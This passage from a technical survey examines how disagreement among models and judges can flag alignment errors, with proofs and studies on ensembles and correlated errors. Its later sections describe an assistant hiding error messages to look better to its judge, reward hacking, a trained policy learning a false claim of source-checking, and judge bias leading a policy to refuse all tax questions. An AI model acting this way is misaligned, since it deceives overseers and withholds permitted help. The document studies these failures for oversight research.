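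The search had five steps.

1. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. Language models wrote a request that set each pair of values against each other, and variants in which the user already leaned towards one of them. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 requests remained.
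3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
4. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. It then matched each model's answer to a point on this range.
5. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the disagreement score.

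In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Suppose six models write it as asked and score 6 for adherence to the task, while six add a warning and score 3. The standard deviation of the scores is 1.5, the study's threshold for high disagreement. A standard deviation of 1.5 or more guarantees that at least two answers are three or more points apart.

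To test whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one that was public at the time. Three language models judged by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". When all five models' answers to a question failed, the researchers suspected that the specification was at fault.

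| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The contrast was sharper between the extremes. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, more than 13 times the 0.7% rate for those with the least. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which requests to examine, although more than 90% of the most contested requests did not make all five models fail. Some of the disagreement among the twelve models probably reflects deliberate differences between developers. Comparing models trained on the same document avoids much of this problem.

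These percentages also depend on the judges. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of the most contested requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

Disagreements between the judges show which wording in the rules needs attention. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The rules needed to cover omissions. In other cases, the rules contradicted each other. If a request was risky but might have come from a legitimate researcher, answering it broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions".

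The specification also had gaps. When a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun, and all their answers complied with the specification. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, but the specification gave no reason to prefer these more helpful answers to those that only refused.

A search based on disagreement would have missed at least one apparent conflict. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so there was no disagreement to flag. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues thought the refusals broke the instruction to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion.

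### What an examiner can do

*The Hard Part Is ∆* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026) proposes first asking whether better measurement would make a value conflict disappear. If so, somebody should improve the measurement. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which value takes priority. The proposal is conceptual and comes with only a toy benchmark, but the question is a practical way to sort flagged cases.

| What the examiner finds | Response |
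|---|---|
| Too few answers to show a pattern | Collect more labels |
| Judges understood the request differently | Ask for context |
| Judges applied different or conflicting rules | Revise the rule and judge again |
| Judges share a reading and the rules but still disagree | Keep separate models for separate groups, or choose how to combine them |

Collecting more labels can show whether people are divided, even when it can't resolve the division. Suppose 90% of people would give the same answer. With three judges, there is a 27% chance that at least one dissents, so a two-to-one vote is weak evidence of a real split. With ten judges, the chance that four or more dissent is only about 1%.

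The examiner should also ask some of the same judges the question again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect a weak preference or none at all. If judges reverse their answers a week later, their disagreement doesn't reflect settled values, and it would be a mistake to train separate models to reproduce it. Plain errors need different treatment. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of judgment, such as when two annotators prefer the same answer but disagree about whether the other is "normal" or "bad".

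For an ambiguous request, the examiner can add the missing facts and have people judge both versions. The examiner can also include a response that asks the user what they meant, though language-model judges may undervalue it. In *Diverging Preferences*, one judge gave clarifying questions an average score of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for answers that covered several interpretations of the request.

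After revising a rule, developers need to find the earlier labels that depended on the old wording. Otherwise the models will train on two versions of the rule, and the examiner may mistake the resulting disagreement for another dispute about values.

If a disagreement-based loop uses only one model per group, a real dispute between groups produces high variance in every round, and the loop keeps sending the case to people who have already answered. Training at least two models per group avoids this because the loop can then distinguish variance between groups from variance within them. If the first group's models predict 0.95 and 0.90 and the second group's predict 0.10 and 0.05, nearly all the variance is between the groups, and more labels would add little. If each group's two models predict 0.95 and 0.05, the variance is within the groups, and the case needs more labels. The drawback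 is that each group has to supply enough judgments to train its own models.

### One answer or several

Some decisions require a single answer. A train can't follow both tracks, and a company can't apply two conflicting privacy rules to the same shared record. A rule that applies to everyone is easier to predict and challenge than one that changes with the user's presumed group. Ali and colleagues also found low agreement within groups, so a system that inferred a woman's preferences from other women's ratings would often be wrong about her.

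A single answer can come from asking people what they value instead of averaging their snap judgments. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model helps interview people about their values in a situation and the results feed into a shared target that participants endorse. If people can reach agreement this way, keeping the models permanently separate would preserve a division they might prefer to resolve.

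The case for preserving the division is strongest when following a majority's mild preference would seriously harm a minority, as with the Pell Grant. Policy training makes this worse because it can turn a 60% preference into nearly uniform behaviour. Some experimental evidence also supports preserving the division. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes. However, each answer had about three ratings, so training on every rating also used more examples, which may explain part of the gain.

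Researchers distinguish several ways for a model to preserve a division of opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) tries to match a model's distribution of answers to people's, which in the two-group example would mean giving A 60% of the time. It notes that other forms may suit other settings, including a steerable model, which adopts a perspective the user specifies, and an "Overton" response, which gives several reasonable answers at once. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still lose it if their last step selects one acceptable answer as the target.

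How to handle a disagreement depends largely on whom the result affects. The length of an answer mainly affects the person reading it, so two readers can have different defaults without either losing anything. Most of the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* seem to be like this. Diverting a train affects people who never chose the rule, and matching the distribution of opinion would mean deciding at random what happens to them. A vote or a deliberative process is easier to defend in such cases. Developers can keep each group's labels after the vote, so that if people later choose a different way to combine them, nobody has to judge the cases again.

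## When agreement among models is a guarantee

A review loop that sends people only the cases on which models disagree relies on the models being right when they all agree, because nobody checks those cases. Under certain assumptions, unanimous predictions are always right, but each step of the proof depends on an assumption that a real ensemble may not meet.

### Eliminating value functions

Let a value function be a rule that predicts, for every possible action, whether a particular person would approve of it. Suppose a system starts with N value functions, one of which is true, meaning that it matches the person's judgment on every action. Suppose also that the person always answers correctly. For each action it considers, the system compares the predictions of all the remaining functions. If they agree, it relies on their prediction. If they don't, it asks the person and discards every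 function that predicted the wrong answer.

1. The system never discards the true function, because that function always predicts the person's answer.
2. Whenever the remaining functions agree, the true one is among them, so their shared prediction is right. The system therefore never makes an error.
3. The system asks only when at least two functions make different predictions. At least one of them is wrong, so each answer removes at least one function.
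4. The set starts with N functions and always keeps at least one, so the system asks at most N − 1 questions.

With 1,024 functions, the system makes no errors and asks at most 1,023 questions.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) uses this argument for learners that may answer "I don't know" but must not be wrong. In one example, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons, there are 380 ways to fill the two roles, so the owner needs at most 379 observations to predict the outcome for any of about a million possible groups.

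The proof doesn't depend on which cases come up, and Li and colleagues let an adversary choose them. Guarantees in machine learning often cover only new cases drawn from the same source as the training data. This one would also cover a trolley dilemma that nobody had faced. That makes it attractive for predicting human judgments, a use that *Reliable prediction* discusses.

A well-chosen question can remove far more than one function. If every question splits the remaining functions evenly, ten answers reduce 1,024 functions to one. But such questions may not exist. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, shows this with rules that each single out one item. Suppose there are 1,024 plans, the person objects to exactly one of them, and each value function predicts an objection to a different plan. Learning that a plan is acceptable then removes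 only the function that predicted an objection to it, so the system may need 1,023 questions. A disagreement score wouldn't help it choose which plan to ask about first, because the vote-counting score starts at about 0.001 for every plan.

### Accepting a few errors

The system could instead follow the majority of the remaining functions and learn the right answer after it acts. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the functions are wrong, and removing them shrinks the set by at least half. A set of N functions can halve at most log₂ N times before only the true one is left. With 1,024 functions, the system makes at most ten errors and never has to ask before acting.

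In the example with one bad plan, this method makes one error, which is to carry out the plan that the person objects to. The bound counts errors without regard to how serious they are, so it allows this error even if the plan would kill someone.

Sayedi and colleagues studied compromises between the two methods. Suppose the system may make one mistake. It asks when the minority contains at least 32 functions, the square root of the original 1,024, and otherwise follows the majority. Before the first mistake, each question removes at least 32 functions, so the system asks at most 32 questions. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 functions, and the system can then use elimination to avoid another. The total is at most 64 questions, and adjusting the threshold as the set shrinks lowers this limit to about 45.

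| Mistakes allowed | Maximum number of questions for 1,024 functions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Developers make the same trade-off whenever they set a threshold for flagging cases. Ignoring small minorities of models saves a lot of human work, but the system then acts on some cases where the minority is right.

### Query by committee

When there are too many functions to compare, a system can compare a few chosen at random. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed the simplest version, with a committee of two. The system draws a case at random from those it will have to judge, picks two of the remaining functions at random, and asks for the answer only if they differ. If a share F of the remaining functions predicts one answer, the chance of asking is

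2F(1 − F)

The chance that two randomly drawn functions disagree is 50% when the functions are evenly split, 18% when a tenth of them differ from the rest, and about 0.2% when one in 1,024 does. The method can therefore miss a function that differs, and no longer rules out errors completely.

The guarantee is a low error rate from few questions. Freund and colleagues assume that the true function is a random draw from a distribution the system knows, called the prior. After any number of answers, each remaining function is then as likely to be the true one as the prior implies, so a randomly chosen remaining function disagrees with the truth as often as two randomly chosen remaining functions disagree with each other. Under this assumption, the system can estimate its error rate from disagreement alone, without asking anyone.

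The stopping rule uses this fact: the system stops once the two functions have agreed on enough cases in a row. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a system that has asked 20 questions needs about 1,030 consecutive agreements.

Freund and colleagues proved that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases examined, if each question is expected to provide at least a fixed amount of information. They showed that this condition holds for perceptrons, which are rules that add up weighted features and check whether the total is above zero, when the weights and cases are spread fairly evenly.

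They also explain why a search for the most informative question can fail. Suppose a person has one limit for a plan's cost and another for its risk, and each case tests only one of them. A question in the middle of the plausible range for either limit removes half of the remaining possibilities. A search that always picks cost could therefore cut the possibilities by a factor of a million in 20 questions without narrowing the range for risk at all. Drawing cases at random avoids this, because cases about risk keep coming up and the functions keep disagreeing about them. A loop that constructs its own questions needs some other way to spread them across both limits.

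The prior doesn't have to be exactly right. If it understates the probability of some functions by up to a factor of ten, the bound on the number of cases to examine rises about a hundredfold, but the number of questions rises much less. There is no guarantee if the prior gives the true function zero probability.

### Deferring to a demonstrator

People don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so it isn't safe to eliminate a function because of one answer. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) replaces elimination with weights. Its system imitates a person, called the demonstrator. It starts with a list of models that each give a probability for every action the demonstrator might take. Models that predict the demonstrator's actions well gain weight. At each step, the imitator does the following:

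1. It keeps the models it takes seriously. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the models differ, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

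Suppose one model gives a driver a 70% chance of braking and a 30% chance of swerving, and another gives 50% for each. The lower probability is 50% for braking and 30% for swerving. These add up to 80%, so the imitator makes a query the remaining 20% of the time. If one model gave braking a 100% chance and the other gave swerving a 100% chance, the imitator would always make a query.

As long as the true model is on the imitator's list of plausible models, the imitator never itself chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. With 1,024 equally weighted models, setting α to 1/102,400 makes this probability at least 99%.

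The cost is a very weak limit on the number of questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then over all time

expected sum of θ³ ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

For the 1,024 models and two actions, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Even a small limit on this sum would allow the system to keep asking questions forever. For example, if θ started at 1 and fell in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, the sum would be finite, but the system would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop.

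Cohen and colleagues also give an upper limit on the probability of a bad event over a whole run, based on its probability under the demonstrator. This limit would matter most to someone deploying the imitator, but with the same 1,024 models, it is below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about e⁻³⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Their toy example went much better than these worst cases. The imitator took over an employee's job of recommending restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the employee an average of 487 times per run. Only about three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of those steps. The simulated clients would quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes, and none quit. However, the list of models included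 the correct model of the employee by design.

### Guarantees for learning from comparisons

Two results for preference learning also allow for noise in people's judgments. Both assume that a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights, determines how likely people are to prefer one response to another. A single-layer head on a frozen language model has this form, with the model's list of numbers as the features.

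*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) treats the problem as a contextual dueling bandit. In each round, the system receives a prompt, picks two answers, and decides whether to ask a person which is better. An answer's true reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the difference between the two rewards determines the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. The system asks only if the two answers differ in a way that its earlier labels don't cover well.

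Ji and colleagues limit both the number of questions and the regret, which is the total reward lost by not giving the best answer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

regret: d²/Δ, questions: d²/Δ²

where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best answer to a prompt and any worse one. Neither limit grows with the number of rounds. But halving Δ quadruples the limit on questions, and going from 10 features to 4,096 multiplies it by about 168,000. The system also needs to know Δ in advance, and if it doesn't, Ji and colleagues suggest trying a range of values.

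Ji and colleagues also tested a practical version, ADPO, which trains a language model directly on preferences. It uses a label from the dataset when the model's implied rewards for two answers are close, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. ADPO averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks with about 32,000 labels, while standard training averaged 58.7 with 62,000. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover ADPO. Like AERO, ADPO trains on confident predictions that nobody checks, and a wide gap between two implied rewards doesn't show that the model has learned from similar cases.

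Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set the stricter goal of correctly predicting the preferred answer for every pair in a fixed pool. They assume that the log-odds of preferring the first answer are a weighted sum of the pair's features, and that no pair is an exact tie. For each pair, they calculate a range of plausible log-odds and concentrate on pairs whose range includes zero. A method that always asks about the widest range would choose a pair with a range from 1 to 5 over one with a range from −0.2 to 0.6, even though every value from 1 to 5 favors the first answer and only the second pair's winner is uncertain.

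The number of labels that Zhao and Jun's main method needs depends on how close the pairs in the pool really are. If no pair's true log-odds exceed 2, the leading term in their bound is within a factor of about 1.2 of the minimum for any method with the same guarantee, ignoring logarithms and fixed constants. If the log-odds reach 5, that factor rises to about 19. They give an example in which one of d features has a small weight ε and the rest have a weight of 1. A standard method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while a simpler version of their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε at 0.1, those expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

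Most of the labels go to near-ties under a guarantee like this. If developers judged each pair separately, they would need roughly 1,100 times as many labels for a pair on which people split 51% to 49% as for one on which they split 90% to 10%. That makes sense if every pair in the pool has to be right, but it is a poor use of human time in a search for serious errors in values.

### When the true function is missing

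Suppose the set contains only the consequentialist's and the deontologist's rules, but the person holds the third trolley rule, which requires a net saving of three lives. When the person answers "divert" at five against one, the system removes the deontologist's rule. Only one function is left, so no disagreement can arise. At two against one, that function predicts "divert", and the system acts without asking, although the person would have said "stay".

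The system's own questions can't reveal this mistake. Li and colleagues point out that if the answers rule out every function, the true function was never in the set. But when a question has only two possible answers, the system asks it only if each answer matches the prediction of at least one remaining function, so no answer can rule them all out. To find out that the true function is missing, someone has to ask about cases on which all the remaining functions agree.

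A larger set of functions is more likely to contain the true one, but its members agree less often. For example, if 20 cases each need a yes or a no, a set with every possible pattern of answers has about a million functions and is certain to include the true one. But until the person has answered a case, half of the remaining functions predict yes and half predict no. The person therefore has to answer all 20 cases, because the answers to some give no information about the rest. The system can generalise only if the set leaves out some patterns, and the true pattern may be among those left out.

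The results for preference learning have the same weakness. If the features don't record something that people care about, such as whether someone consented, no choice of weights gives the true preferences. Cohen and colleagues consider it infeasible in many realistic settings to assume that their imitator's list includes the true model, since a computational model will never match a person exactly. They think the imitator would plausibly still avoid a bad event if the closest model on its list rarely causes it, but they haven't proved this.

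### When people give wrong answers

With elimination, a single wrong answer permanently removes the true function. If 1% of answers are wrong at random, the chance of getting through 1,023 questions without a wrong answer is about 1 in 29,000. Even with ten questions, the chance of removing the true function is nearly 10%.

Repeating each question helps if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, as it would if people answered at random a tenth of the time. Asking every question 11 times and taking the majority keeps the total chance of removing the truth below 1%, but requires up to 11,253 answers. Repetition doesn't help with consistent mistakes, such as confusing length with thoroughness.

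When people are divided, the system has to learn a probability instead of a single right answer. Estimating that probability for one question to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 answers by Li and colleagues' formula. Freund and colleagues left open the problem of analyzing query by committee when answers are noisy.

### When the ensemble is only a sample

The elimination proof requires the system to compare every remaining function. A neural network has far too many plausible weight settings for that, so developers train a handful of models. Suppose 10% of plausible models disagree with the rest on some case, and an ensemble consists of five models drawn independently. The chance that the ensemble includes none of that 10% is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, in which case the models agree and nobody examines the case.

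| Models in the ensemble | Chance of no dissenter if 10% dissent | Chance of no dissenter if 1% dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 29 | 5% | 75% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 37% |
| 299 | practically zero | 5% |

If 10% of the plausible models dissent on a case, and every plausible model is equally likely to be the true one, the dissenters are right 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, all five members of an ensemble would on average agree with the majority on about 590, and they would be wrong on about 59 of those.

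Query by committee picks new functions for every case, but a fixed ensemble that lacks a dissenter will miss the case every time. Retraining can give the loop more chances to find one. If developers retrain all five models from new random weights in each of ten rounds, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one dissenter appears is 99.5%, though the search would still have to produce the case in a round when the ensemble includes one. Models that start from the same pretrained network are not independent draws, so the real chance of missing a dissenter is probably higher than these figures suggest.

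## Errors that all the models share

Adding models to an ensemble helps reveal a mistake only if some of the models haven't learned it. Formenti and colleagues' ensemble was still wrong about 8% of the comparisons in the tenth where its members disagreed least, and a loop that flags only contested cases would have sent none of those errors to a person.

### Biased labels and missing considerations

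When annotators make a consistent mistake, such as taking length for thoroughness because they are hurried, every model trained on their labels learns it. Training the models on separate portions of the data doesn't help, because each portion contains the same bias. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only makes the models agree more closely on the mistake.

When a language model is trained with another language model as its judge, a mild bias in the judge can become an absolute rule in the trained model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that the judge's mistakes carry over when they follow a pattern, such as underrating correct answers of one kind. The trained model then refuses to give answers of that kind, even ones it has learned.

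Suppose, hypothetically, that an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer earns 0 and a refusal earns 0.5. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers on most subjects but only 40% on tax law, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average elsewhere and 0.4 on tax law. Since 0.4 is less than a refusal earns, the policy does best by refusing every tax question. A jury of several language models doesn't prevent this if they all tend to reject correct answers about tax.

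Models can also agree because none of them represents something that matters. Suppose developers describe each trolley case to the models only by the number of people on each track. In one case, the person alone on the side track is a railway worker who accepted the risk, and in another it is a child who wandered onto the line. The models receive both cases as "five and one". If nearly all the training cases involved workers, every model will confidently predict "divert" for the child too, even if the person whose judgments they were trained to predict would say "stay".

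Policy training won't remove an error that doesn't affect the reward. *Reward Blindness* (2026) proves this for models that write database queries and earn a reward when a query returns the right rows. For example, a query that should cover only this year's orders, but doesn't limit the date, still returns the right rows if the test database contains no older orders. When queries with and without an error earn the same reward on average, the average training update doesn't make the error more or less frequent. Its frequency can still drift by chance, or because the error tends to occur alongside something that does affect the reward.

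### Leanings from pretraining

Reward models also keep some of the leanings their base language models had before any training on human judgments. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every entry in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. In an earlier test that asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

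Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical comparisons and settings. They tracked how the models ranked words about relationships and words about individual achievement. The gap between the two bases was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Across runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two even with that much data. Some reward models from another team, whose training method preserves more of the base model, showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

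The ranking of "love" came partly from pretraining rather than from the people whose preferences the developers were trying to learn, though it would be odd to call "love" a wrong answer. Five reward models built on Gemma would probably share this leaning, so their disagreement score would not reveal it. An ensemble that included a Llama model might reveal it.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

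Sometimes judges can't see the mistake. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software on a user's computer. The judge sees only a log of the output. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log by adding an instruction to a command, and a failed installation then looks the same as one it never attempted.

The table gives made-up values to the possible outcomes. It assumes that a judge who sees no message thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the step.

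| Outcome | True value | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 5 | 5 |
| Failure with the error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Failure with the error hidden | −6 | −1.5 |
| No attempt | 0 | −1.5 |

If half of installations succeed, an assistant that shows its errors has an average true reward of 0.5, and the judge's estimates also average 0.5. An assistant that hides its errors has an average true reward of −0.5, but the judge's estimates average 1.75. With enough of this judge's comparisons, every reward model will learn to favour hiding errors. The preference would reverse only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

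Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better by making the judge overestimate it. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to keep the judge from underestimating it. Their example is a doctoral student who describes last week's work in such detail at a weekly meeting that no time is left to discuss what to do next.

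"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that a trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both under two conditions. What happened must fully determine what the judge sees, and training must produce a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't the best. The policy shows these problems when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to the judge.

Developers can do better if they know what the judge believes on seeing each log. In four small simulated versions of the software task, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so even unlimited comparisons would reveal only an average of the values the judge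 places on those two outcomes. If an ensemble disagreed about the two values, showing the same judge the same log again wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

Gleave and Irving had suspected that reward models that start from the same pretrained network are too similar to make a good ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). At each size, the versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

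The experiments used three tasks. In two of them, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human comparisons. The third was to summarise news articles without adding unsupported claims, and its reward models learned from examples of whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like their training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged when used to pick the best of many new answers. Given 16 summaries of a post, two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they didn't. Varying the pretraining seed therefore revealed disagreements that didn't appear when only the fine-tuning varied.

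Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and used the average score to choose the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts or the best of 32 assistant answers. A larger reward model then compared each choice with an output from the starting policy. The table shows how often the choice won.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
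|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best throughout. Penalising disagreement worked little better than taking the plain average, and at the largest size it slightly lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries, to 89.5%.

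The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, as an evaluator. It also preferred the answers chosen by ensembles to those chosen by single models. But when they trained policies on the reward models' scores instead of only choosing among answers, evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model. An evaluator trained on the same labels can apparently miss errors for the same reason as the models it checks.

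Using the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues cut the weight of the KL penalty during policy training from 0.03 to 0.01. The average score from the larger model fell from −0.46 to −1.78 for policies trained on a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for policies trained on an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. The ensemble reduced the drop by more than half but didn't prevent it.

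They then identified five changes in the policies' answers that the ensembles had failed to stop. On the assistant task, about half of the answers turned into lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected, so the labels contained little evidence that people favoured lists. On Reddit posts, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest run of text they shared with the original post. People had shown a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, and training exaggerated both. On news articles, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

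These changes may have different causes. The changes in length and copying seem to come from small biases in the labels. The vague news summaries seem to come from an omission in the reward, which measured only whether the article supported a summary, and a summary that makes few claims can contain few errors. The lists are harder to explain. The models had different pretraining seeds but the same design and the same source of text.

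Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a general reason why disagreement within the ensembles did not reveal the errors. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for cases near the line between good and bad answers, but they tend to underestimate it far from the training data. During training, a policy's outputs move away from that data, and all the models may then extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that epistemic neural networks, the approach behind ensembles of small heads, may have the same weakness.

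### How often language models make the same mistake

The T5 models came from a single developer, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the mistakes of language models from different companies also overlap a great deal.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 language models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap would occur even among independent test-takers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

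When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had the same developer or the same design. Pairs of more accurate models were also more likely to do so, even after the researchers accounted for developer and design. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

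Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

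Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 78% of questions, they exceed chance by 12.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.37. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

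Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. They note that they studied only multiple-choice questions and that their results on oversight are correlations. Still, the trend gives reason to doubt that shared errors will disappear as models improve.

Similarity also affects language models that act as judges. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. A review loop with a language model as its judge could therefore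 confirm a shared error.

Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a panel of language models is worth. A standard formula for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

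In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and wrong on 51. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one item that all nine got wrong. If the judges chose the same wrong label on each of those 51 items, about 15% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were mistaken.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for disagreement-based review. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A system that sent a question to a person whenever any model dissented would have caught nearly all of the majority's errors. It would also have sent many questions that the majority had answered correctly, and some of the useful dissent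 may have come from lucky guesses by weak models.

All of these measurements concern tasks with a right answer, so they are only indirect evidence about value judgments. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma and Llama ranked values differently, which is more direct evidence and another reason to mix base models.

### How policy training finds agreed errors

Even a very rare shared error can dominate a policy's behaviour, because policy training raises an answer's odds exponentially with its lead in score. Suppose one answer in 10,000 from the starting policy contains a trick, such as a false claim to have checked the sources, and all the other answers get the same score as each other. The table compares the case where one of five reward models overrates the trick by one point with the case where all five do, when the policy trains on their average score with β at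 0.1.

| | One model overrates it | All five overrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in average score | 0.2 | 1 |
| Variance of the five scores | 0.16 | 0 |
| Factor by which its odds rise | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| Share of answers before training | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Share of answers after training | 0.07% | 69% |

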